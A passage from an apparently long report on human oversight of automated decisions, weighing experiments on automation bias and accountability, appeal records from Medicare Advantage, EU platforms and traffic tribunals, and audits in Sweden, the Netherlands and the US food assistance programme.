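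The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently did not identify the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the software had displayed its inputs, though they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. An auditor who recalculated a sample of scores would probably have found the fault quickly. But without the workers' corrections, the hotline might have closed the cases of some children at high risk before the audit.

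### Whether being answerable improves judgment

People might check software more carefully if they know that someone will question them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an unreliable automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem when the aid did not report it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. An agency that questions its reviewers only about how many files they close should not expect the same benefit.

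Lerner and Tetlock concluded, however, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons. People should know that they will have to justify an opinion before they form it, because once they have committed themselves they tend to defend what they did. They should also not know which answer the audience wants, because they tend to adopt its views if they know them. In some experiments, accountability even led people to give more weight to irrelevant information.

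The review also distinguishes accountability for how a decision was reached from accountability for its outcome. A supervisor might ask how a reviewer found out whose money was in an applicant's account, which is a question about process, or ask only why the grant later proved to be a mistake, which is a question about outcome. Questions about process are more likely to encourage an even-handed look at the evidence, while questions about outcome can make people more defensive. A reasonable decision can also turn out badly, and a reviewer who follows a poor procedure can get a good result by luck.

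The professionals in the European experiment illustrate the problem of a known audience. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, Gaudeul and colleagues found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If those guidelines favoured certain applicants, making these people more answerable to their managers could make discrimination worse. It would be better to make them answerable to an outside auditor, or to a tribunal that hears from rejected applicants. The participants also complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions or the software's had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the software, both of which institutions could provide.

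This research is also relevant to fully automated agencies, because people still design and approve their systems. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that designers should know from the start that an informed outsider will ask how they tested the software. If questions come only after a scandal, they may mostly defend what they have already built. But the experiments tested individuals, and a large organisation can respond to scrutiny by hiring people to write its justifications while everyone else carries on as before.

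### How safeguards affect perceived legitimacy

Another group of experiments measures whether people regard a decision as legitimate or fair. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine online surveys with about 4,200 respondents in the United States. Respondents read short descriptions of companies' automated decisions about advertisements, music, videos, jobs and insurance claims. They then rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, using a slider scored from −100 to +100. In some surveys the descriptions also named a safeguard, such as an appeal to a review board.

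The same researchers studied government decisions in Waldman and Martin (2022), *Governing algorithmic decisions*. There, 294 respondents rated automated decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. The table compares each arrangement with merely notifying people that a computer program made the decision:

| Arrangement | Companies, outcome not mentioned | Companies, good or bad outcome mentioned | Government |
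|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 | Not tested |
| Annual audit by an outside firm | −3.0 | +3.0 | Not tested |
| Professional hired to oversee the decision | −6.5 | No clear difference | +11.1 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 | Not tested |
| No notice or oversight | Not tested | Not tested | −23.0 |

Appeals did best among the safeguards for companies' decisions, and mattered most when the outcome was bad. Bad outcomes had an average rating of −4 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 when it mentioned an appeal. Good outcomes averaged 33 with no safeguard and 36 with an appeal. But the no-safeguard and appeal ratings came from separate surveys, so differences between the respondents may explain part of the gain. The 8-point advantage of appeals over notice is more reliable because both ratings came from the same survey.

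Appeals did little to raise the ratings of decisions that people thought improper. When a decision was bad for the person and partly based on race, an appeal raised its rating from −44 to −33. In the surveys where some decisions depended on race or the day of the week, none of the safeguards was clearly better than notice. Martin and Waldman conclude that policymakers should consider limiting what information algorithms may use, and for what purposes, rather than requiring procedural safeguards.

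The results for human oversight conflict. Hiring a professional raised the legitimacy of government decisions but lowered or did not affect the legitimacy of companies' decisions. Perhaps people expect more of governments. The descriptions of government decisions also gave error rates of between 10 and 50 per cent, which may have made an overseer seem more necessary. The benefit was greatest for parole, at 19 points over notice, and was not statistically significant for potholes. Neither study's description said that the professional would check every case, so both are poor tests of a case reviewer.

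Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong government decisions reduced perceived legitimacy by 10.8 points on average, almost exactly as much as the overseer raised it. A government might therefore gain about as much legitimacy by announcing an overseer as by cutting its errors from 40 to 30 per cent, although cutting them from 20 to 10 per cent would gain more, about 18 points. The overseer raised legitimacy even though the descriptions gave no evidence that the overseer had prevented any errors, which lends some support to Green's warning that the promise of oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt.

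*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared oversight and appeals in the same experiment. The 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

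People thought the procedure was fairer when they could contest the decision, and explanations made them feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Of the earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite, one found that combining humans and software improved perceived fairness, and another found no evidence that it did.

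Participants saw no significant difference in procedural fairness between two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could submit objections and new information, but the original system would decide again. In the other, a different human would make a new decision from the original information. An appeal like the first would let the South African woman with R700 explain her neighbour's deposit, while one like the second would give her a human decision-maker but no chance to add evidence. She needs both a human decision-maker and the chance to add evidence, a combination the study did not test.

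Participants also felt that Kim had little chance to express her views, even with a right to appeal. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated that chance at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. In written answers, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, though 47 liked the speed of a process without it. These comments suggest that people may want a human involved for some purpose that the bank's limited checks did not serve.

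In an experiment on social media moderation, by contrast, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found that none of the appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer than having no appeal did. Participants who wrote appeals objected to the particular decision, but also to automation and to the purpose of moderation itself. An appeal body that can only restore a post cannot address the last two objections. The difference from Yurrita's results may also reflect the task, since Kim's supporters only read about an appeal instead of writing one.

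*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) later examined what would make appeals more useful. It found that people wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a clear indication of who was responsible. A website with an appeal button would provide none of these.

### What short experiments leave out

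Ratings of perceived legitimacy do not measure accountability in Bovens's sense, because they do not show whether a forum questioned the organisation or imposed consequences. Someone may approve of an appeal board without knowing whether it can change a decision, or disapprove of an audit that would force a company to correct thousands of decisions. Martin and Waldman warn that adopting a particular safeguard does not make an automated decision legitimate in a democratic society. Their respondents also judged other people's cases, whereas a person who has lost her income may care less about the procedure and more about how soon she will be paid.

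Experiments on reviewers have a similar gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks with indirect measures of success. In a short task, nobody risks a career by overriding the software, calls a union when managers forbid overrides, or expects to explain a refusal in court. A permanent official with a strong union may resist bad software more than a paid participant in an experiment would, while a temporary worker with a daily target may resist it less. The Allegheny study is more realistic because it covers more than a year of real work with the software, but it describes only one office.

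None of these experiments compares case reviewers with audits and appeals in the same agency by counting the errors each leaves. An agency could run this test by randomly assigning some offices to review every refusal and others to spend the same hours on audits and appeals. Independent examiners would check a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which office made them. This would measure accuracy far better than a survey can. It would not show how many reviewers would refuse an unlawful order, because no agency could responsibly give one as a test.

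## What appeal records show

Appeals heard by a human can replace a human decision-maker in each case only if people who receive wrong decisions appeal and the appeals correct those decisions. Organisations that hear appeals publish counts of real cases, which offer evidence of whether this happens in practice; experiments cannot establish that. The most important figures are the take-up rate (the share of people entitled to appeal who do so) and the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions changed in the person's favour). Records from American health insurers, online platforms and traffic cameras suggest that appeals often help the people who bring them, but few people appeal.

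### Refusals by American health insurers

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, run by private insurers that receive a fixed sum per patient and so may profit from refusing care. Nearly all these members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some treatments.

The latest full count, for 2024, is in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the refusals (11.5 per cent) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, at least in part. The appeal and reversal rates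 are close to the 10 and 80 per cent in the earlier invented example.

KFF's newer analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), gives a reversal rate of 67 per cent for 2025. This figure covers only the six largest insurers and excludes urgent requests, so it does not mean that reversals fell. Insurers now have to publish these percentages on their websites, but not the number of appeals behind them, so an insurer that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

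Clinical staff at Medicare Advantage insurers review requests, sometimes with the help of artificial intelligence, so an appeal is often a second human look at the case. This means the program isn't a pure test of automated decisions, but its records still show how many people appeal when the first decision goes against them.

Take-up and reversal rates vary with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports federal inspectors' findings on three kinds of care after a hospital stay, which the table adds to the 2024 totals. The last column multiplies the take-up rate by the reversal rate.

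| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals reversed | All refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals reversed a fairly similar share of all refusals for nursing facilities (17 per cent) and long-term care hospitals (13 per cent). Reversal rates, which count only appealed refusals, are much higher for nursing facilities, but this does not show that insurers made far worse decisions about them. The remaining refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong in either group.

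### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases than those who don't. This is the selection problem. Their success rate cannot simply be applied to everyone else, but it does set limits on the error rate. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and v the share of those appeals that succeed. If every reversal corrects a mistake and every refusal that survives an appeal was right, then:

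lowest possible error rate among refusals = a × v

highest possible error rate among refusals = a × v + (1 − a)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the limits are 9.3 and 97.8 per cent. They are so far apart because the answer depends almost entirely on the refusals that nobody appealed. Of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 115 and insurers reversed 93, which is consistent with any of these totals:

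| Assumption about the 885 refusals that nobody appealed | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None was wrong | 93 |
| One in ten was wrong | 181 |
| They were wrong as often as the appealed refusals | 807 |
| All were wrong | 978 |

Unappealed refusals are presumably wrong no more often than appealed ones, since a patient with a good case has more reason to appeal. On that assumption, the upper limit on the error rate falls to the reversal rate, 80.7 per cent. A range of 9 to 81 per cent is still too wide to be of much use to a regulator.

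Even the lower limit may be too high, because a reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. A doctor may have left a document out of the request and supplied it on appeal. Insurers also have a reason to concede appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing that review harms the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to concede them than to defend the refusals.

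A random sample can narrow the range, because it includes people who never appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (US HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of 247 refusals by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's rules. If the case depended on medical need, a doctor also reviewed it, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors treated the care as necessary.

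The inspectors estimated that 13.3 per cent of the refusals were for care that met Medicare's rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3 per cent). More than 80 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed that year, but most patients who did not appeal had apparently received a correct decision under the rules. Using the reversal rate as an estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

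Low take-up of appeals does not show that patients were satisfied. For every 1,000 refusals, about 133 were wrongful, and insurers had reversed only about 28 of those when the inspectors asked for the files three months later. These figures are rough because the sample contained only a few dozen wrongful refusals. In one of the uncorrected cases, an insurer had refused a scan to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare's rules do not require.

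The insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone had appealed. One of these patients had cancer of the womb lining. A human corrected the decision on appeal, but she still waited five weeks for a scan to find out how far the cancer had spread.

The sample also suggests that some reversals are not corrections. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6 per cent of all refusals on appeal, about twice the inspectors' figure of 2.8 per cent. The two figures cover different insurers and periods, but new documents and tactical concessions could explain part of the gap.

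### Complaints about online platforms

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users appeal free of charge when an online platform removes a post, suspends an account or decides to leave a reported post up. Platforms may use software to make the original decision, but they must decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. Without the right to complain to the platform, users would have had to accept those decisions or go to court. Calculating the share of eligible decisions that users contested would also require the number they could have contested.

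The number of complaints also raises doubts about what "supervision" means. Spending five minutes on each would have occupied about 4,300 people full-time for two years. Large companies can afford that, but the law does not clearly require it. A platform could let software propose an answer to every complaint while staff oversaw the process, so human review might be nominal at the only stage where the law provides for it.

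A user whose complaint a platform rejects can go to an independent dispute body certified under Article 21. According to Pingen, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, while platforms rejected roughly 115 million complaints. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, and eligible cases rose ninefold between those two months. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could review the content.

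That 59 per cent is subject to more selection than the insurers' figure. The user had to know about the centre and bring an eligible dispute, and the centre had to be able to see the content. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reported that the centre criticised platforms, especially YouTube, for lack of cooperation. The rate would be too low for disputed decisions as a whole if a platform cooperated mainly in cases it expected to win, and too high if it cooperated mainly in cases it meant to concede.

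Platform appeals have one advantage over benefit appeals, which seldom reveal mistakes in the applicant's favour because an agency that pays the wrong person has no one to complain about it. When a platform wrongly leaves a harmful post up, the person who reported it can complain. The centre disagreed with platforms in 63 per cent of cases about content left up and 52 per cent of cases about removals.

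The dispute bodies cost users little or nothing, as the centre's chief executive explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), but their decisions are not binding, so they cannot force a platform to comply. In Bovens's terms, the forum can question and judge, but a platform that ignores it may face no consequences. The bodies are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* found that they report on different periods, and that one of them, RTR, does not publish how many final decisions it has made.

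Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about Facebook and Instagram, and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board hears only a handful of cases, which it chooses because they raise wider questions. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, so for nearly everyone who appealed, it was closer to an auditor than to an appeal body. It overturned Meta in 14 of the 20, but this 70 per cent reversal rate is almost no guide to Meta's decisions on ordinary posts, because the Board deliberately looks for difficult ones.

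### Fines from traffic cameras

In Wales and in England outside London, independent lawyers at the Traffic Penalty Tribunal hear appeals against fines from more than 300 authorities. Officers issue most parking fines in person, but cameras detect most of the other offences. The figures below come from the tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). The success rate is calculated from appeals that the tribunal allowed or refused.

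| Type of fine | Allowed | Refused | Success rate | Allowed because the authority did not contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 1,160 | 1,650 | 41% | 866 |
| Moving traffic, such as banned turns | 531 | 1,033 | 34% | 321 |
| Clean air zone | 1,681 | 1,856 | 48% | 1,337 |
| Dartford crossing charge | 467 | 93 | 83% | 450 |

In most successful appeals, the authority stopped contesting the case before an adjudicator ruled. Motorists often send the tribunal evidence that the authority has not seen, such as proof that they had sold the car. Neither a camera nor a reviewer who saw only the photograph could detect the sale, so an appeal can correct a mistake that a check before the fine would miss.

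The Dartford figures also show how much a reversal rate depends on its denominator. The tribunal closed 2,384 of these cases but allowed or refused only 560. It closes others through settlements or orders to pay. The success rate is 83 per cent of the cases allowed or refused, but 20 per cent of all closed cases.

Very few penalty notices lead to an appeal. Moran's *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually* (2025) reports that authorities in London issued 9,462,185 notices in 2024–25. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) records 48,484 appeals that year, or about one for every 195 notices. Adjudicators allowed 19,625 and refused 23,569. By the formulas above, the share of wrongly issued notices could be anything from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent. Nobody believes the higher figure, but the appeal record cannot rule it out. Motorists must also complain to the authority before they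 can appeal, and the authority cancels some wrongly issued notices before they reach the tribunal.

Cameras on city buses in New York use software from Hayden AI to photograph vehicles that block bus lanes. According to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025), a programming error caused the system to repeat the same mistake, producing about 800 mistaken tickets. The system issued about 3,000 more during what should have been a 60-day warning period. The car news site Motor1 reported that nearly 900 legally parked cars were ticketed, and that drivers received photographs showing they had parked legally, even though a human reviews each ticket.

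A driver whom OPB names as Han received more than ten of these tickets. He contested them in court with little success, then went to a local television station. After the station reported the story, he received a flurry of apology letters. Neither the person who reviewed each ticket nor Han's individual challenges had exposed the fault. The publicity led to a correction for everybody, which the warning period should have produced before anyone paid a fine. By June 2026 the programme covered 62 bus routes, with fines from $50 to $250, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026).

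### Who fails to appeal

Appeal counts rarely include a person's income, first language or health, and people who never appeal have no appeal file. The evidence on who does not appeal is therefore mostly indirect, but some of it is troubling.

The government's own Medicare plan, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, published appeal figures for 2022. KFF reports them by service:

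| Service refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals successful |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient procedures | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The equipment includes powered wheelchairs and mattresses that prevent pressure sores. People who needed it were the least likely to appeal and the most likely to win. Perhaps only those with overwhelming cases appealed, in which case few errors went uncorrected. Or disabled people and small suppliers may have been unable to manage an appeal, and many wrong refusals were never corrected. The appeal record fits both explanations. To tell which is right, an agency would have to review a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

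Health can also affect who needs an appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40 per cent of nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. Some of these refusals may have been justified because the residents already received care. But a frail resident often depends on a relative or staff member to appeal.

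Money affects the decision to appeal even where the appeal is free. The Independent reports that a London penalty notice can cost up to £160, usually halved for anyone who pays within 14 days. Suppose a motorist loses the discount by appealing and has the average 45 per cent chance of success. Paying at once costs £80, while appealing costs £88 on average, before counting her time. She would do better to pay, although she has nearly an even chance of owing nothing. Someone who could not find £160 if she lost has an even stronger reason to give up. Patients face a similar pressure, because many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge in hospital while they wait for a decision about where they can go next.

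Language is a barrier even for people who speak the official language. KFF found that a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with particular terms their insurer used. It shuts others out completely. The DSA Observatory notes that Hungary's dispute body for online platforms works only in Hungarian and charges a small fee. London's adjudicators offer sign language interpreters and help with the form, but only to people who ask.

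Deadlines and procedural rules exclude other people. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal did not register 1,367 appeals in 2025–26 because they came at the wrong time, from the wrong person or without enough information, but it gave reasons so that people could try again. In London, enforcement authorities referred another 5,755 cases to the adjudicators after motorists made declarations to a court, such as that they had never received a notice or a reply. The adjudicators thought a number of these declarations were unfounded, but where they were true, the motorist had missed the deadline without knowing about it.

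### Whether reversals change the system

Medicare Advantage shows how correcting individual cases can leave their cause in place. Inspectors reported in 2018 that insurers had reversed about 75 per cent of their own refusals that were appealed between 2014 and 2016. They recommended closer oversight of appeals data, but the federal agency that runs Medicare had not carried out the recommendation by March 2022. Reversal rates were above 80 per cent every year from 2019 to 2024.

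The inspectors' 2026 report on nursing facilities describes the same problem in more detail. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose methods are also being litigated, processed half of all the requests. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals that patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, in Becker's Payer Issues, puts the rate for UnitedHealth as a whole at 99.7 per cent. An insurer that loses nearly every appeal has been notified of the problem hundreds of times. The inspectors recommended that the Medicare agency fix whatever was going wrong in the first review, and the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

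Sometimes an appeal leads an institution to fix the fault behind a decision. In a case from the inspectors' 2019 sample, an insurer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiotherapy because its software had misread the dates of an earlier approval. The clinic disputed the refusal with a screenshot of the approval. The insurer paid and reported that it had updated the software.

But in another case, the fault came to light because inspectors requested a file, not because anyone appealed. An insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer found, without needing appeals from the providers involved, that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

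The Oversight Board rules on individual posts and can also recommend changes to how Meta moderates content. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's pictures about breast cancer symptoms because they showed nipples. The Board overturned the removal in January 2021 and asked Meta to improve how its software recognises text on images. Meta changed the software to better identify posts about breast cancer and send them to a person for review. One appeal may have protected many other users, although Meta was free to reject the recommendation.

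Traffic tribunals are less able to do this. One adjudicator's decision does not bind another, so a motorist who proves that a sign was misleading does not win the case for others penalised because of the same sign. London Tribunals also complains that authorities often drop cases without saying why. If an authority abandons 50 appeals about the same junction, an outsider cannot tell whether the sign was wrong or the staff were too busy to reply.

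Adjudicators cannot cancel a fine out of sympathy. In London they can refuse an appeal but recommend that the authority reconsider the case for compelling reasons. In 2024–25 authorities accepted 190 such recommendations, including those deemed accepted by default, and rejected 87. An adjudicator may therefore have less discretion than the official who issued the fine. An agency that removes its case reviewers cannot assume that its appeal body will be able to make the exceptions those reviewers could.

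### Raising take-up

Defenders of appeals can reply that few people appeal because of how organisations design the process. One remedy is to reopen cases automatically. When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the organisation would find everyone the rule affected, as the insurer did with the 163 claims, and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. The organisation would need records that link each decision to the rule behind it. This remedy also works only for errors with a common cause, so it would not help a patient if someone overlooked their doctor's letter.

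Organisations can also send cases to an independent reviewer automatically. Medicare Advantage does this when an insurer upholds its own refusal, while Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, does not. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 47 per cent in Medicaid. KFF reports that the inspectors suggested insurers look more carefully at a first appeal when an outsider may review their decision. The difference in reversal rates is weak evidence for this, because the programmes differ in many other ways. Automatic review also starts only after the patient has appealed once, and nearly nine in ten patients do not appeal a refusal.

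Suspending a decision until the appeal is over removes the pressure to accept it. A motorist who appeals to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal pays only after losing, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* protected welfare payments in a similar way. Suspension is harder when the decision refuses something the person does not yet have. A patient waiting for a scan gains nothing from a suspended refusal unless the insurer pays for the scan in the meantime and accepts that it may not get the money back.

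Representation may help most where the representative has a reason to act. Patients or their hospitals appealed 36 per cent of refusals for long-term care hospitals, three times the overall rate. These patients are among the sickest, so they probably did not do the paperwork themselves. Hospitals have staff who know the procedure, and they have a reason to appeal because they want to free the bed. Applicants who are refused a benefit have no such representative unless the state pays for one.

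If these measures succeeded, reversal rates would probably fall, because more people with weak cases would appeal. An official who judged the appeal system by its reversal rate might conclude that it had become less useful, even though it was correcting more mistakes.

The most thorough measure would be for a second person to review every refusal, whether or not anyone appealed. In 2024, Medicare Advantage would have needed 4.1 million of these reviews, compared with 52.8 million if a person had reviewed every request. At half an hour each, they would take about 2 million hours, less than half the time it would take to spend five minutes on every request. If refusals also took effect only after this review, the organisation would have restored a human reviewer for the decisions that harm people most.

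## What audits of decision systems have found

Unlike an appeal body, an auditor can examine decisions that nobody challenged. The word "audit" covers several different exercises. A state audit office examines how an agency runs a programme and reports to parliament. In quality control, examiners draw a random sample of decisions and work through each one again. In a commissioned bias audit, an organisation hires a firm to compare how its software treats different groups, such as men and women.

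| | State audit office | Re-checking a random sample | Commissioned bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Swedish audit of automated decisions | US food assistance | Hiring software in New York City |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through a budget the agency does not control | Federal and state governments | The employer or the software's vendor |
| Who sees the result | Parliament and the public | Both governments; the public sees each state's error rate | The client; the public sees a summary if the client posts it |
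| What must follow | The government replies to parliament, but the agency may reject the advice | A correction plan, and possibly a large bill, if the error rate is too high | Nothing beyond publication |

### Swedish agencies that did not know their error rates

Swedish law lets agencies automate decisions with few special conditions, so Sweden is a good place to see how carefully agencies check their software when no statute prescribes how. The Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency, personal income tax at the Tax Agency and learner's permits at the Transport Agency. These three agencies made about 80 per cent of the 121 million fully automated decisions the office counted in 2019.

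Automation sped up decisions. The administrative cost of all three programmes also fell, although the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Treatment became more uniform because every case went through the same automatic checks and the same criteria determined which cases went to an officer. But the agencies did not always treat similar cases alike once they reached an officer.

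The auditors' main criticism was that the agencies rarely checked whether fully automated decisions were correct. The agencies worked systematically to make sure the software functioned, but working software can still misapply the law, as the Dutch student finance system did. The Swedish agencies named the translation of legislation into code as a critical step. If 1 per cent of the automated decisions in 2019 were wrong, 1.2 million people or companies received a wrong decision, and the agencies had no good way to find them.

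The auditors also told the Tax Agency to clarify who was responsible for its automated decisions, and found that some of them had no clear, readable documentation. A forum that wanted to question the agency about such a decision would have had trouble finding out whom to ask and what the software had done.

The office told all three agencies to follow up their automated decisions, but it did not recommend putting a person back into each case. It even suggested that the Transport Agency automate more learner's permits. The auditors had examined the agencies' controls, so parliament learned that the agencies did not know their error rates, but the office's summary does not estimate how many decisions were wrong.

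### Nine Dutch algorithms

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using against the same basic requirements. These covered who was responsible, the quality of the data and model, privacy, and computer security. Six of the nine failed at least one requirement. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in software that predicted where crimes would occur.

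Because the Court judged each algorithm separately, parliament can question a minister about a specific finding. The Court chose the nine algorithms rather than sampling them at random, so the audit does not show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are defective. Meeting the requirements also does not prove that the resulting decisions are right.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, a 2025 paper, discusses an audit of software at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile did not include ethnic origin, but it selected students with a migration background more often. Staff then investigated the selected students, so human decision-makers had not prevented the bias. The government apologised in 2024 and later promised to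 repay the students.

The paper also lists obstacles auditors often face, including restricted access to data and uncertainty about which measure of fairness suits the case. It adds that the law does not always require auditors' reports to be public, which makes it harder to learn from them.

### Food assistance and the price of an error

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets them and how much. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. State examiners go back through the file, interview the household, check its income and other facts, and calculate the benefit again. Federal staff re-examine part of the sample and adjust the state's result if they disagree with its examiners. In outline:

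payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid to the sample

Suppose three households each received $300 but should have received $300, $220 and $360. The state overpaid one by $80 and underpaid another by $60, so its error rate is $140 ÷ $900, or 15.6 per cent. Subtracting the underpayment from the overpayment would give 2.2 per cent and hide the underpayment. Errors below a small dollar threshold do not count.

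The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes the results each June. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. USDA (2025) put the previous year's rate at 10.93 per cent and noted that the rate does not measure fraud. State employees interview applicants and decide SNAP cases, so errors amounted to roughly one dollar in ten even with a human handling each case. Software alone might do no better, because some errors arise when a household does not report a change in its income. But these figures allow a comparison that the Swedish agencies could not make for their automated decisions.

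A law passed in July 2025 made far more money depend on the rate. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of their residents' benefits. The share is 5 per cent for a rate below 8 per cent, 10 per cent for a rate from 8 to below 10 per cent, and 15 per cent for a rate of 10 per cent or more. These states must also submit a plan to correct the causes of their errors.

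Because liability rises in steps, a state that pays out $1 billion in benefits owes nothing if its error rate is 5.9 per cent and $50 million if it is 6 per cent, although the difference in wrong payments is only $1 million. Nebraska received a federal commendation for a rate of exactly 5.9 per cent, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026). Chance could easily have pushed that rate to 6 per cent or higher, since a sample of 1,000 cases has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points at that level, if one treats the rate as a share of cases instead of dollars. APHSA, the states' own association, warns in *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) that the rates can fluctuate significantly. According to Grocery Dive, states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first year of payments, which gives each state two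 chances to get a low rate by luck.

A more serious problem is that the payment error rate covers only households that receive SNAP. Examiners check refusals in a separate sample, and the result does not affect what the state pays. This creates the bias towards refusal that Mashaw criticised, because a caseworker in doubt protects her state by refusing the application or demanding more documents. The law may reduce wrong payments partly by increasing wrong refusals, and the published rate would then improve.

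The law allows states with error rates above about 13.3 per cent to begin paying a year or two later than the others, so a state just below that level would have saved money by making more mistakes.

States also have a reason to influence the examiners, whom they employ. When much smaller penalties and bonuses depended on the rate, the USDA found that many states had biased their reviews, and it published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. Several states later paid to settle allegations that they had manipulated their figures. Federal re-checking makes manipulation harder, but it covers only part of each sample.

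It is too early to know how states will respond to the new law, because, as APHSA points out, the 2025 error rates mostly reflect how states worked before it passed. Feeding America (2026), a charity that supports food banks, attributes the errors to unintentional mistakes by agencies with outdated technology and too few staff. If that is right, the states with the highest rates will have to pay for better systems as well as 15 per cent of the benefits.

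### New York's audits of hiring software

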